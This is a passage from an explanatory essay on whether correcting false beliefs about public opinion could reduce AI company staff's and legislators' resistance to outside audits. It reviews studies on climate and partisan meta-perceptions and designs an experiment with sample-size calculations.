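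One reason may be that the Germans had little to correct. They typically guessed that 47 percent supported a carbon tax, and the true figure in the same survey was 41 percent. Measured support also depended on how the question was asked. Participants read that 73 percent thought taxing aviation fuel was a rather good idea, yet only 60 percent of the survey's control group agreed that Germany should impose such a tax. Anyone who tried to correct beliefs about AI regulation would have the same difficulty, because the share of opponents in American polls varies so much with the wording.

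In a test in 11 countries, telling people how many others held pro-climate views was largely ineffective. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* reports that people in every country had underestimated the number, by between 7.5 points in Indonesia and 20.8 in Brazil. Learning the real figures may have made them slightly more willing to express a pro-climate opinion, but the estimated effect was only 0.05, and the likely range included zero.

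Tiede's team compared what people said with what they did. In one survey, 37 percent said they would give 1 percent of their household income to the conservation charity WWF, but only 4 percent did so when they had the chance. In later surveys, people who learned that 68 percent of others were willing to give became more willing too, but their donations did not obviously change. Mauro Bertolotti, a psychologist who wasn't involved, told Milligan that he doubted such simplified tests reflect how people decide to donate in real life. Still, the results are a reason for caution about relying on what people say. An employee of an AI company could tell a researcher that she would welcome an outside audit, then stay silent while her employer lobbies against one.

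### Why correcting a belief may not change behaviour

Barnfield and colleagues draw on earlier psychological work to describe how learning about public opinion might change what people do. People might feel freer to act on a view they had kept to themselves, think that action is more likely to succeed, or take others' agreement as a sign that the view is correct. Someone who already supports AI testing, says so openly and thinks a law is likely has no reason to behave differently after reading a poll.

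Sometimes resistance has a cause other than the false belief, and correcting the belief leaves that cause in place. OpenAI, for example, could learn that the public thinks well of its engineers and still not want to delay a release by three months.

Even when the belief affects resistance, the effect of correcting it shrinks at each step. Suppose an AI company's staff expect the public to rate them 20 points lower than it really does, and a correction removes half of that error. If each point of error had lowered their support for an audit by 0.2 points, their support rises by 2 points. If that gain fades as fast as the effects on dislike did in the megastudy, about 0.6 points remain after two weeks. These numbers are invented, except for the rate of fading, but only a very strong link between feeling misjudged and opposing audits would produce an effect large enough to matter in Congress.

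### What correction could do for each group

An accurate poll would make AI companies feel less misjudged only if they currently overestimate the public's hostility, as the earlier example with invented ratings showed. The public's complaint that companies put profit before safety is also partly true, so a truthful account of their conduct would confirm some of the criticism they resent.

It might be more useful to correct what employees believe about one another. Psychologists You and Lee found that partisans feel more pressure from their own side to hate the other party than most people on their side would like. Correcting this misperception reduced both dislike of the other party and support for violence, according to *Polarization in multidisciplinary perspective*. An engineer at Meta may likewise think her colleagues oppose outside testing when many quietly favour it. Learning the truth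 might not change her opinion, but it could make her more willing to state it at a meeting.

Whether correcting false images reduces resistance could depend on how a company treats dissent. In *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance*, Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand modeled mathematically how people come to misjudge public opinion. In their model, accurate information works best in cultures with flexible norms, while making it less risky to speak up is more effective in strict cultures. The model is about societies, but if it applies to firms, legal protection for whistleblowers would do more than sharing the results of a staff survey at a company that punishes disagreement.

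Legislators have a practical reason to correct their mistakes about voters, who can remove them from office. Sparkman and colleagues cite a study of congressional staff, many of whom underestimated how popular limits on carbon pollution were in their own districts. If legislators similarly underestimate support for AI regulation, a good local poll might persuade some of them to support a safety bill. But the poll would correct their image of voters and might not change their view of AI companies. A senator who stopped thinking of AI developers as greedy might even see less need for the bill.

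The evidence on trust and on voluntary programmes also gives little reason to expect that a kinder view of AI companies would raise public support for rules. Information about regulators would be more useful for voters who oppose a rule because they think officials couldn't enforce it, but only if those officials were competent.

Safety advocates who think all developers are reckless might negotiate more readily if they knew that many AI experts also want regulation. They might also accept a weaker bill. Whether that is progress depends on what the bill leaves out, which can't be learned from an experiment that measures only willingness to compromise.

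### A decisive experiment

To test the claim properly, researchers would have to correct AI company employees' beliefs about how the public sees them and compare the effect with that of a rule's cost. They would first ask a representative sample of the public to rate these employees from 0 to 100 on honesty, concern for others and competence. The average would be the true rating that employees later try to guess.

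The participants would be researchers, engineers, policy staff and managers at several AI companies. They would answer anonymously, so their employers couldn't see what they said. Each would first rate people in the industry on the same three qualities, which measures self-image, and then guess the public's average ratings, which measures meta-perception. A small payment for accurate guesses would discourage them from exaggerating.

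The researchers could score the errors as in *Why partisans feel hated*, by subtracting the guess from the true rating. A positive score means the person expected too much hostility, and a negative score means they expected too little.

Next, a computer would randomly assign each participant to one of four arms:

| | Audit delays each release by two weeks | Audit delays each release by four months |
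|---|---|---|
| **Sees only their own guess** | Arm 1 | Arm 2 |
| **Sees their guess and the public's real rating** | Arm 3 | Arm 4 |

Everyone would then read the same proposal for a compulsory outside audit, with only the length of the delay varying. They would rate, from 0 to 100, how insulted they feel by the public's opinion of them and how strongly they support the audit. To measure behaviour, the researchers would give each person $10 to divide among a group campaigning for the audit, a group campaigning against it, and themselves. Two weeks later, the researchers would repeat the questions and offer another $10.

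If feeling misjudged causes opposition, seeing the real rating should make people with positive scores feel less insulted and support the audit more, and do the opposite for people with negative scores. If people feel less insulted but don't support the audit more, the insult didn't cause their opposition. If the longer delay lowers support by 15 points while the correction raises it by 2, the delay explains opposition better than the insult does.

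The main comparison should include only people who expected too much hostility, because in the whole sample the two opposite effects could cancel out. The number of these people needed on each side of the comparison, with and without the correction, is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here *d* is the effect size in standard deviations. The 1.96 sets a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. For a small effect of 0.2, slightly below that of the best correction in the megastudy, n is 15.68 ÷ 0.04, or 392.

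The experiment would need many more invitations than that. The table is based on a guess that 70 percent of staff overestimate hostility. It also assumes that 7.8 percent of those invited take part, as in the experiment on legislators, and that 72 percent of participants return for the second survey, as in the German climate experiment.

| | Effect of 0.2 | Effect of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| People who expect too much hostility, with and without the correction | 784 | 3,136 |
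| All participants who finish both surveys | 1,120 | 4,480 |
| Participants at the start | 1,556 | 6,223 |
| Invitations | about 20,000 | about 80,000 |

Researchers would need fewer participants if they asked about support for audits before the correction as well as after it. If the two answers had a correlation of 0.7, the study would need only about half as many people, because the researchers could adjust for differences that existed from the start. However, some participants might repeat their first answer to seem consistent.

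Sending even 10,000 invitations would probably require the companies' help, and the companies most willing to help may be the least hostile to regulation. The results also wouldn't show how chief executives would react, since there are too few of them for an experiment. Researchers could run a similar test on state legislators, but the earlier study contacted nearly all of them and got 534 replies. An experiment that split 534 people into two groups could reliably detect only effects of about 0.24 standard deviations or more.

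A separate experiment on the public would be much easier. Researchers could ask 3,136 adults to guess how many safety promises AI companies have kept, show half of them the published evidence, and then ask everyone about compulsory testing. This sample would be large enough to detect an average effect of 0.1. The experiment would also show whether learning that the companies behaved better than expected makes people less interested in regulating them.
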